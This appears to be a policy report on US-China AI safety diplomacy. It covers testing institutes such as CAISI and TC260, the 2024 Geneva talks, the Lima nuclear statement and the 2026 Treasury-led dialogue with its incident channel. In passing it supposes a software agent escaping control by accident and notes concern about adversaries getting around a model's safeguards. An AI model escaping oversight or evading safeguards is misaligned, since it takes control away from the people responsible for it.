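CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It has more experience testing advanced models than any other part of the US government, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their models.

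These agreements are voluntary. CAISI cannot license a model, delay its release or order a company to hand over records, so it could tell a Chinese counterpart what it had found but not promise that the company would fix it. This is one half of the expertise-authority gap. Because CAISI depends on companies for access, they also have some influence over what it passes on. If a company feared that its test results would reach Beijing, it could stop providing access, and CAISI would know less about the models it was supposed to discuss.

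In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Department of War. The Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order. CAISI published its Kimi K3 assessment in July, so either the pause had ended or it did not cover Chinese models.

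A foreign institute could cope with a change of director at CAISI, since technical staff often stay longer than their directors. The interruption in publishing is more worrying, because if CAISI needs permission to publish its findings at home, it will surely need permission to share them with China.

The June order may also limit what CAISI can share. It created a process, led by the security agencies with CAISI's help, for judging which models have advanced hacking abilities. Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The benchmark is classified because the thresholds could reveal something about American cyber operations. If more of CAISI's work moves into this process, its staff will be able to discuss less with foreigners.

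Another difficulty is that CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls on AI chips, so a Chinese delegation would be meeting a branch of the department that restricts China's purchases. In 2026 the department also used export rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, out of concern that adversaries would get around its safeguards. Giving Chinese testers access to an unreleased American model would presumably be harder still.

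The Energy Department's work is even more secret. Since April 2024, its National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment. The tests check whether a model would help someone obtain a nuclear or radiological weapon. According to Asia Society, no other part of the US government has regularly run classified tests of such models.

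The laboratories and Anthropic also built classifiers, programs that detect dangerous nuclear questions. Other developers are learning the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The test questions remain secret because recognizing a correct answer requires knowledge of weapons design. Even in this field, states can share a method for building a safeguard without revealing the information it protects. China's weapons laboratories could build their own version with their own secrets.

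### China's testers and standard-setters

China created CnAISDA in response to a diplomatic problem. In 2024, as the Biden administration prepared the first meeting of the international network of safety institutes, people involved in AI policy abroad told Chinese contacts that China would need its own institute even to be considered. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, parts of the Chinese bureaucracy then competed to control the institute. The government eventually chose an association of existing organisations, which it presented at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

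The association leaves model testing to members such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. CAICT's safety tests have covered more than 20 subjects, including hazardous chemicals. The association also has links with respected figures such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Sheehan heard that the association sits under the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, but he is unsure whether it has any power beyond that of its members.

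CnAISDA would therefore be a useful host for talks between scientists but a poor place to send a warning. If an American contacted it about a dangerous model, the people there could understand the problem but would then have to work out which ministry to tell.

The bodies with more direct influence over Chinese companies belong to a different part of the state. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and makes developers register many AI services and test them before release. It relies on two technical organisations. The standards committee TC260 writes detailed requirements for companies, and CNCERT, the national computer emergency centre, coordinates responses to cyberattacks.

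In September 2025, TC260 and CNCERT published version 2.0 of China's AI safety governance framework. It classifies risks at length, giving considerable attention to extreme ones such as loss of human control, and covers the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. TC260 is now using it as a plan for new standards, many of them from a new working group on AI safety and security (WG9). Sheehan expects this group to become important to how Chinese officials understand the most advanced models.

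TC260 may therefore be a more natural counterpart to CAISI than the association whose name resembles an institute's. Li proposes liaisons who would carry the results of unofficial US-China talks to NIST and TC260. Those results could include the bilingual glossary of AI terms written by experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University. The two standards bodies could then use the same definitions without their governments signing an agreement.

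TC260's connection with the regulator is an advantage because a standard can end up governing what Chinese companies do. But for most of the past five years the regulator has been chiefly concerned with political content, and it has little experience of discussing technical rules with foreign officials. American testers would also have to keep an exchange on dangerous capabilities from helping with censorship, because methods for stopping a model from explaining how to make a pathogen could also stop it from discussing a protest.

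### Weapons laboratories as a precedent

American and Russian weapons laboratories did much more sensitive work together in the 1990s. This work grew out of the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured the yield of a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites and found that they had similar jobs and worries. In February 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union broke up, the directors of Russia's two main weapons laboratories visited their American counterparts, the heads of Los Alamos and Livermore, who then travelled to the closed Russian cities of Sarov and Snezhinsk.

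The scientists began with physics that neither government considered too secret to share. In 1993 teams from Los Alamos and Sarov carried out joint experiments that used explosives to create very strong magnetic fields. By then the greater worry was theft of nuclear material. Russian institutes held large quantities of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and many had poor inventories and guards who went unpaid for months. An official programme to improve security had already begun, but negotiators had made slow progress on its terms.

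In 1994 the US Energy Department let its laboratories contract directly with Russian institutes. Russian engineers installed radiation detectors at exits, better locks and computerised record systems. Their American colleagues helped design the work and paid for much of it. The first sites had working systems within months. The work went quickly because the laboratories dealt with people they already knew and began with places that were easier to access, before the most secret buildings.

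The arrangement became less personal as it grew. The Energy Department merged the laboratories' work with the official programme in the late 1990s. American officials wanted to see what they were paying for, and the Russian security services restricted visits. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Energy Department suspended most contact between the laboratories. At the end of that year, Russia told American officials it would stop most of the joint security work.

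The precedent is encouraging for AI testers because experts from rival states protected dangerous material without exchanging weapon designs, and kept working together through serious disputes, including the one over Kosovo in 1999. But conditions were unusually good. Russia needed money, which China does not. The laboratories had custody of the material they were securing, whereas CAISI has no control over the models it tests. Even under those conditions, the exchange ended after more than twenty years when the wider relationship broke down.

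### What the 2025 studies found

Two studies from 2025 tried to identify technical subjects on which rivals could work together. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for subjects on which the two countries already agree. It used 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, from governments, companies and legal scholars. Researchers read them in the original languages, marked 430 passages by the risk or policy each discussed, and judged whether the two countries' views overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly.

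Overlap was strong on the need for models to be reliable and for users to know how they work, and moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and testing. On testing, American documents focused on how much a model would add to what a person could already do, for example in making a biological weapon. CAICT had placed hazardous chemicals in the category of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model that repeated a dangerous fact from a textbook could fail the Chinese test but pass the American one, so scores the two sides exchanged for the same model could measure different things.

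Parts of the study are out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden order on AI that Trump revoked in January 2025. The researchers gathered their documents in April 2024, well before TC260 and CNCERT published their new framework, so Chinese views on extreme risks are probably closer to American ones now than the study found. The study is still useful for showing where definitions need work. It found weak overlap on risk assessments and on what developers should disclose, which is awkward for governments that now want to report incidents to each other.

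Bucknall and colleagues examined four risks of cooperation. It might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets from another field such as cyber defence, or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. They judged how serious each risk was in four areas of work.

| Area of work | More capable AI everywhere | Help for the rival | Exposure of other secrets | Chance to do harm |
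|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking a claim about a system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and good practices, including rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure covers shared software and computers. The study concludes that verification and protocols suit rivals better than the other two areas, but it does not advise against the latter.

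These ratings are the judgements of 22 researchers, who did not measure leaks or weigh the dangers against the benefits. Still, the exchange of evaluation methods that Bessent expects in the US-China dialogue falls in one of the areas they rated riskier. A common definition of an AI incident and a list of what a report should contain would come under protocols, the area they rated safest. The incident channel needs both anyway, so they would be a better first assignment for the testers than joint evaluations.

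### Does technical exchange leak capability?

The argument against a technical channel is that safety knowledge and capability are hard to separate. A tester who explains how to find a model's most dangerous skills also explains how to bring them out. American models lead in hacking, so the United States would probably reveal more than it learned. Even Chinese testers with a sincere interest in safety would have good reason to ask detailed questions, and American testers could easily say too much while trying to help.

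Supporters of exchange reply that the two sides can choose what to discuss. Bucknall and colleagues point to the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic idea of locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The early locks were simple enough to explain without describing the weapon. The later Open Skies Treaty allowed foreign observation flights over member countries' territory but limited what the cameras could record. Testers could similarly discuss how to score a test while keeping the questions to themselves.

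Much of the material is also already public. The Americans' forty hacking puzzles came from an open collection, and Chinese engineers can read the report on o1 as easily as British engineers can. This weakens the objection, but it also raises doubts about what an official exchange would add. It would mainly let each side ask questions. A published score does not show whether a government considers it alarming, or whether the testers think a failure came from the model or from their own software. Officials can answer such questions without revealing a new technique.

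The harm from disclosing a secret also depends on how long the secret would have stayed valuable. UK AISI found that two recent open models from Chinese developers performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If Chinese developers will soon reach the same point anyway, disclosing a test technique does less harm than the objection implies. However, a few months is a long time when someone is looking for security flaws in a power grid. The reply is therefore convincing for definitions, scoring and incident rules, but much less so for detailed work on hacking or biological weapons.

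A technical exchange can also end over an accusation. In the 1990s American nuclear laboratories had a smaller programme with their Chinese counterparts on arms-control verification and the protection of nuclear material. In 1998 the two sides demonstrated security equipment in Beijing. The following year a congressional committee under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American weapon designs. Its main charges concerned espionage rather than the exchange, but the scandal ended the exchange. CAISI would be at least as exposed, given that one director lost his job over a previous employer. Its staff would need a written list of permitted topics, approved in advance by the security agencies, if only to show Congress afterwards that they had kept to it.

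## Delegations led by diplomats and the White House

Every interagency delegation goes abroad with a fuller version of the list of permitted topics that CAISI's staff would need, because officials from several agencies can speak for one government only if they have agreed beforehand on what to say. In most negotiations, the foreign ministry or the leader's own staff has to secure that agreement. US diplomats and White House staff did so for the only official AI dialogue between the United States and China under Biden, held in Geneva in May 2024.

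### How a delegation gets its position

In Washington, the lead body is often an office of the State Department or a directorate of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's staff for foreign policy and defence. It drafts talking points and answers to likely questions, then sends them to every agency with a stake in the subject. Each agency approves the text, asks for changes or objects, a step officials call clearance. Talking points on AI might need clearance from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Treasury and several intelligence agencies before the delegation travels.

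If two agencies can't agree, the dispute goes to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to the agencies' deputy heads, then to the cabinet members and finally to the president. Few disputes get that far, because officials don't want to bother the president about the wording of a sentence. They can usually settle them by making the sentence vaguer or adding another for the agency that objected. For a binding agreement, the State Department's rules also require formal authority to negotiate and sign.

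China follows a similar process. The lead ministry drafts a position and asks the other ministries to countersign it. Ministries have the same rank and can't overrule one another, so disputes go to the State Council or to a Party body, which for foreign policy is the Central Foreign Affairs Commission. This limits the foreign ministry's influence on AI. According to Asia Society, it lacks the rank and the budget to direct the bodies that manage the technology, such as the planning commission, the internet regulator and the armed forces.

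Clearance widens the agenda because an agency that can object to a paper can also add to it. A trade official will bring up chips, a human rights office will bring up surveillance, and a development office will bring up what poorer countries might gain. Clearance also slows each answer, because a delegate can promise only what the paper covers. If asked something new, the delegate can repeat the nearest approved sentence or say that the government will reply later. Even calling Washington would have been awkward from Geneva, because 9 a.m. in Geneva was 3 a.m. in Washington.

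NSC officials Maher Bitar and Tarun Chhabra spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event* (2024) a month after the Geneva talks, while they were drafting a presidential memorandum on AI and national security. Bitar said the group working on it was very large and included the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and its laboratories, the State Department, and parts of the Homeland Security and Justice Departments. Biden had asked for the memorandum within 270 days, but he signed it on 24 October 2024, almost a year after the request.

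Talking points for a one-day meeting are much shorter and can be approved in weeks. But a text that set a notification threshold would be more like the memorandum, because it would specify what many of the same agencies had to disclose to a rival.

### Who went to Geneva

According to Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, Blinken and Wang Yi agreed in Beijing to hold the talks, five months after the presidents' agreement in California. The delegations met on 14 May 2024.

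| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leads | Tarun Chhabra, NSC senior director for technology and national security; Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs |
| Other bodies | Department of Commerce | Ministry of Science and Technology; National Development and Reform Commission; Cyberspace Administration; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; office of the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission |

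The two governments' accounts agree on which bodies took part. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists the same six Chinese participants as the Chinese foreign ministry's account, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated. Only the Chinese account identifies Yang Tao and his department. Neither government mentioned anyone from a defence ministry or specified which part of Commerce attended. Not knowing which part makes the talks harder to judge, because Commerce could have sent model testers, export-control officials or both.

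Observers disagreed about the delegates' rank. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS, calls them "mid-level officials", while PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* calls them "high-level envoys". "Mid-level" seems closer, since none of the three leads was a minister or a minister's deputy. They could explain their governments' policies and report back, but they would have needed approval from above to concede anything important.

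The Party commission's presence was unusual. Sheehan notes that China normally conducts diplomacy through state bodies, although the Party holds the real power. He would like Party commissions to take part more often. An official from the commission's office could at least report to Wang Yi, who directed that office, without going through the ministries.

### Two agendas

The United States and China described the agenda of their Geneva talks differently before the meeting began. On 13 May the White House announced an exchange of views on how each side understood the risks of advanced AI systems and meant to address them. A senior American official called the talks groundwork for later rounds and limited them to risk and safety, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. China's foreign ministry announced a wider agenda that day, covering technological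 risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

The last item left room to discuss American restrictions on chips, but an American official told the South China Morning Post (2024) that policies to protect technology were "not up for negotiation". A colleague told the newspaper that another reason for going was that other countries would take American ideas about safe AI more seriously if they saw Washington engaging with China on the risks. The United States could achieve that aim just by attending.

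At the meeting the Americans raised the benefits of AI for developing countries, the need for safe and trustworthy systems, and the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The White House didn't explain the last point, which Geopolitechs took to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese side wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and objected to American "restrictions and repression", in the words of CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). Both governments acknowledged that AI brings opportunities and risks, and promised to carry out what their presidents had agreed in California.

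The delegations issued no joint statement and announced no project. Neither government's account mentioned a specific danger from advanced models, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The American statement is only a few sentences long, yet it mentions sustainable development and global consensus. This suggests that several offices contributed to it, though only the drafters could confirm this.

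### What followed

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Wang Yi near Beijing on 27 and 28 August. Afterwards China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced an agreement to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time" (*Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication*, 2024). The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) reports that the two men discussed "next steps" on AI safety and risk, but does not mention a second round.

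No second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025. The Trump administration showed little interest, and AI diplomacy between the two countries was mostly about chips and computing power, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The governments agreed on a new dialogue only in May 2026, this time under the Treasury.

### Why Geneva produced so little

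Commentators offer four explanations for why the meeting achieved so little and why the governments did not meet again, and they often treat these two questions as one.

Asia Society argues that the main reason the channel did not survive the change of administration was that general diplomats and NSC staff ran it, rather than institutions that could test advanced models and had authority over them. This explanation has some merit, since the special envoy's post disappeared under Trump while the safety institute survived as CAISI. A channel between two institutes might have been more likely to survive.

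But Asia Society itself finds that American officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's safety researchers. Staffing also explains little about the eight months before Trump took office, when the people who had gone to Geneva still had their jobs.

Sources disagree about who lacked expertise. Asia Society finds it sorely lacking in the Geneva talks as a whole. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the same mismatch.

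The lists of agencies can't settle this, because a ministry with excellent engineers may still send a diplomat. The word "technical" may also have different meanings in the two accounts. An NSC official who works on AI full time knows far more about it than most diplomats, but can't run a test for dangerous capabilities.

Singer's larger point that the two sides expected different conversations has better support, because both governments showed this publicly the day before they met. China's choice of lead also supports it, since China picked the department that manages relations with the United States, although its arms control department was already responsible for international talks on governing AI. Geopolitechs concluded that Beijing saw the dialogue chiefly as a way to steady the relationship, much as it had treated talks on climate change, while Washington wanted a professional exchange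 about risk.

The newsletter's author had noticed a similar gap at unofficial meetings. American experts kept asking whether China took catastrophic risks seriously, while many Chinese experts worried more about their country's right to develop AI. Some thought China was ahead in regulation because its companies already had to carry out safety assessments, whereas Congress had passed no AI law and the United States relied largely on voluntary promises. Chinese officials who shared this view would have had little reason to value an American assurance about safety, particularly with an election six months away.

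Export controls made these differences harder to bridge. Singer notes that the United States rejected any "chips for safety" deal, in which it would ease the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. The American delegation in Geneva had authority on the subject, since it included Chhabra, who said at the June event in Washington that he and his colleagues had developed the controls. But he did not intend to bargain over them. He said his team had told Beijing directly that the aim was to keep advanced AI from the Chinese armed forces and intelligence services, not to hold back China's economy, though he conceded that there might be side effects.

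However, the controls did not stop China from meeting the United States in Geneva, though the main ones had been in place since October 2022. At a meeting in August, Wang Yi urged Sullivan to end American "suppression" of Chinese technology and also agreed to a second round of talks. China evidently thought it could discuss AI risks while objecting to the chip controls.

The change of administration is the simplest explanation for the lack of further talks after January 2025. The new president had no obligation to continue his predecessor's dialogue, and neither government had signed anything that would have made dropping it awkward. But this can't explain why no second round took place in 2024. The phrase "at an appropriate time" set no date, and the American election was approaching. If the delegations had kept the same instructions, a second meeting would probably have ended in the same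 exchange of complaints, so neither side had much reason to hurry.

On this evidence, conflicting aims and the refusal to bargain over chips best explain the poor result in Geneva, and the change of administration best explains why the dialogue then lapsed. Better technical staff could have helped only once the two governments had agreed to hold a technical discussion. Such a discussion may be easier now. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, with results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found similar to his company's.

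### The Lima statement

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, at a summit of Pacific countries, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for care in developing military AI. The nuclear statement is short and almost nobody would argue with it, but the two governments took more than a year to agree on it, according to *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026).

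He gives two reasons for the delay. Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies, so agreeing with the United States would mean taking a different position from Russia.

The dates make it doubtful that the May 2024 dialogue in Geneva "produced an agreement later that year", as aisafetychina says in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. If the negotiation took more than a year, it had begun by November 2023, about six months before the Geneva meeting.

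In early May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly urged China and Russia to match declarations by the United States, Britain and France that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. Neither the American nor the Chinese account of the Geneva meeting mentions the subject. A week after the meeting, RSIS proposed the subject for future talks.

Sullivan treats Geneva as a separate event that had no significant results, although the two sides identified areas of risk for further work. He ran the high-level channel with Wang Yi and would naturally think well of it, but his chronology fits the other evidence. Geneva probably contributed indirectly. It showed officials in both capitals that they could discuss AI without a scandal, which may have made it easier to raise the subject with the two presidents.

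The Lima statement is also evidence that generalists can achieve something on AI. The governments had to decide whether they were willing to make it, which for China meant weighing its relations with Russia. They didn't need to test any models. People close to the two leaders were well placed to settle that question. They would have been much less useful if the presidents had wanted to define a dangerous level of hacking ability, or even to list the tasks in nuclear command that software should not perform.

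Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposes roughly this division of work. Officials would build on Lima with a formal dialogue about military AI. More scientists would join unofficial talks, including "Track 1.5" meetings between officials and private experts. But a technical understanding reached unofficially still needs an agency at home to adopt it.

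### If China's arms control department led

The Chinese foreign ministry has since assigned its Department of Arms Control to coordinate AI policy across the ministry, and the department's head is titled coordinator for AI affairs. Sheehan thinks a delegation under this department would be an improvement on the 2024 delegation.

The officials would know the subject better. People who negotiate about AI at the United Nations already know what loss of control means and are used to arguing over definitions, which an incident channel will need. They would also have a natural American counterpart in the State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability, which deals with escalation and emerging technology. Arms control officials did not lead either delegation in Geneva.

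Some of the problems in Geneva would recur. Any Chinese delegation would object to export controls if instructed to, whichever department led it. The department might press even harder for a central role for the United Nations, since its officials would be defending their own work there. It would also still belong to a ministry that can't evaluate AI models and has no power over the companies that build them. Asia Society finds that the ministry depends heavily on outsiders for technical advice, including the institute at Tsinghua University founded by Xue Lan, who also chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. A delegation could include such advisers, but they couldn't commit the internet regulator to anything.

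Habits learned in arms control may also work poorly for AI. Inspectors can count missiles and warheads, as Sullivan observes, but it is much harder to count algorithms or find out everything an algorithm can do. The same model may help both a chemist and a terrorist. Officials trained to limit what states do to each other would have to deal with criminals, software faults and firms competing for customers. Asia Society suspects that an arms control framework could be unworkable for talks on testing and releasing commercial models, because so much money is at stake.

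The department has a poor recent record of keeping talks going. In November 2023 its head, Sun Xiaobo, went to Washington for a rare official discussion of nuclear arms control. In July 2024 China suspended talks on arms control and non-proliferation in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan. A different department handled the AI dialogue, and six weeks later Wang Yi was still willing to agree to another round.

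If the arms control department had been in charge, China might well have suspended the AI talks too. That is a reason to limit the department to a working group on nuclear and military items and put someone else in charge of the rest of the dialogue, including any line for warnings. With Vice Premier He Lifeng leading for China in 2026, the department can probably expect a working group at most anyway.

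## The Treasury-led dialogue of 2026

The US Treasury came to lead the AI talks because it was already negotiating with China about trade. In 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng several times to discuss tariffs, rare earths and TikTok. Their session in Madrid on 14 September was the fourth in four months, according to Business Today's *US, China hold trade talks in Madrid amid tech disputes* (2025). NDTV Profit's *US, China Reach Framework For Trump-Xi Meeting* reports that He Lifeng brought China's trade representative, Li Chenggang, and a vice finance minister, Liao Min, to Kuala Lumpur that October. The two teams knew each other well by the time Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026.

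### How AI joined the trade talks

Bessent spoke publicly about the AI talks before China did. China's foreign ministry confirmed his remarks on 19 May, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* (2026). The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, told reporters that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) does not name a ministry to lead it.

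Liao Min helped set up the talks. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai wrote after the summit that the two governments had not decided who would be on their teams, but cited a Reuters report that the trade negotiators were now coordinating most AI issues. The analysts reasoned that the negotiators already had a fairly frequent and stable channel after many rounds of trade talks, while no other officials had one for AI. They also expected the trade negotiators' role to bring more attention to trade-related subjects such as export controls.

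In July, Reuters reported that the governments planned to hold the talks in September, before Xi's visit to Washington (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). The talks were to focus on the risks of advanced models and the protection of intellectual property. Chinese commentators suspected that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead (Asia Times, 2026).

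The teams met in New York on Sunday 20 September, with He Lifeng leading for China opposite Bessent and Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is a short account, mostly about trade, with one sentence on AI at the end. Four days later China's commerce ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, then in its eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz reports that Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel, a more specific aim than either Chinese account suggests. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

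He Lifeng has thus led for China since the talks began. China Daily's account does not mention Liao Min, though he may have attended. Global Times' *China holds separate financial dialogues with EU, Russia* (2026) reports that Liao was still vice finance minister on 23 November, when he co-chaired a meeting with European officials on economic policy. If he is still the working-level contact for AI, that role is a small part of his job.

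He Lifeng avoids one of the foreign ministry's difficulties because, as a vice premier, he can call other ministries together and press for an answer. But another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, is responsible for science and technology, and the internet regulator answers to a Party commission, so He Lifeng would still need their support before promising what Chinese AI companies would do.

### The September texts

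The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, Washington time. Xinhua published the Chinese list of results, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), on 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the AI passages from both documents, which differ in only a few words.

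| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Lead body | Not stated | Not stated |

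The wording is so similar that officials must have negotiated it together. The word "next" implies that both governments count the New York talks as the first exchange. Only the American text allowed for an October meeting, but this made little difference because both governments planned for November.

The two governments disagreed openly about terminology. Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence", and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and kept using "AI". The claim that China accepted the term therefore comes only from the US side.

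The choice of term could matter for the incident channel's rules. Many researchers reserve "super intelligence" for systems far more capable than people. If negotiators left the term undefined, someone could later argue that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident" and so required no warning.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, added a purpose that neither passage mentions. He said the presidents had agreed to work together through the dialogue to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Misuse is something people do, so his phrase does not obviously cover a software agent that escapes by accident.

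It is also unclear whether the new dialogue still belongs to the trade talks. The commerce ministry had placed the New York exchange under the trade consultation mechanism. Two days later, the Chinese list included an endorsement of that mechanism in its fifth item and a separate announcement of the AI Dialogue in its seventh, after cooperation on narcotics. Wang said the leaders wanted political and diplomatic channels to play a coordinating role while trade and finance departments strengthened their contacts, according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Chinese-sponsored supplement in the Los Angeles Times. He was describing the whole relationship, but his ministry could cite the remark if it wanted a larger part in the AI talks.

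American officials stressed the dialogue's limits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump said of sharing AI with China, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that the dialogue must not drift toward global governance, according to Stan. China's delegation in Geneva had asked for a central United Nations role in governing AI, so Kratsios's condition ruled out something China had wanted for at least two years.

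### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue's purpose to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said he had set it up "at President Trump's direction", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Besides the exchange of testing methods and the incident channel, he expected the two sides to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of AI. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

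No Chinese text includes such a detailed agenda. EconoTimes notes that China's summary did not mention tests before release or human authority over important decisions. Chinese officials may have accepted these subjects in private, but Bessent is the only public source for that. His account also appears to conflict with Trump's remark about not opening up, though Bessent may have meant only that American testers could explain how they score a model without giving China access to one.

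Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, and Xi asked for more communication on trade, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Global Times reports that Xi also said the two countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

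The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. He asked for human involvement in "any military decisions", ruled out autonomy for "major military actions", and said that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. The third version, which AsiaOne also records, is weaker than the other two because a commander could satisfy it by ordering an operation and leaving every later choice to software.

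Xi's published words are compatible with all three versions. A leader who wants AI under human control presumably wants people to decide on attacks. But Xi was speaking about AI in general, and the Chinese account presents his sentence as something he urged on Trump, not something they had agreed on. Only the American side has claimed an understanding on military AI.

The November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons had firmer support, because both governments included it in their written accounts of the Lima meeting. Beijing may accept the new principle but dislike Washington announcing it, or Bessent may have treated a general remark by Xi as consent to a specific rule. A sentence in a joint text would show which explanation is right.

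### Did the dialogue meet separately in November?

The summit may not have been the "next exchange" that both governments had promised. The Straits Times reported that Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue, but he later described what the presidents had agreed and did not describe a session between delegations. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange. The Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網 later reported the date as 27 November.

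A date reported in the press does not establish that the delegates met, who they were or what they decided. An account from at least one of the governments would be better evidence, preferably with a list of the participating agencies like those the governments published after Geneva.

Trump and Xi are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They will probably have to settle the tariff reductions there and decide what to do about their trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. Bessent and He Lifeng will therefore be preparing the year's most difficult trade decisions in the weeks when they should also be following up on AI.

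### The case for a Treasury lead

The main advantage of this arrangement is Bessent's access to Trump. Trump makes many decisions about China himself, and an official he doesn't trust could make a promise and see him reverse it a day later. Bessent travelled with him to Shenzhen and described the results on television the next day. The Americans who led the Geneva talks were two or more levels below their president and could hardly have spoken for him like this.

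The Treasury also has Chinese counterparts who remained in contact through a change of US administration. In September 2023, under Biden, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and He Lifeng set up an economic working group, and Liao Min headed its Chinese side. He Lifeng and Liao Min both went on to deal with Bessent, so the Treasury did not have to find new contacts after the election, whereas the Geneva channel lapsed when its American leaders left office.

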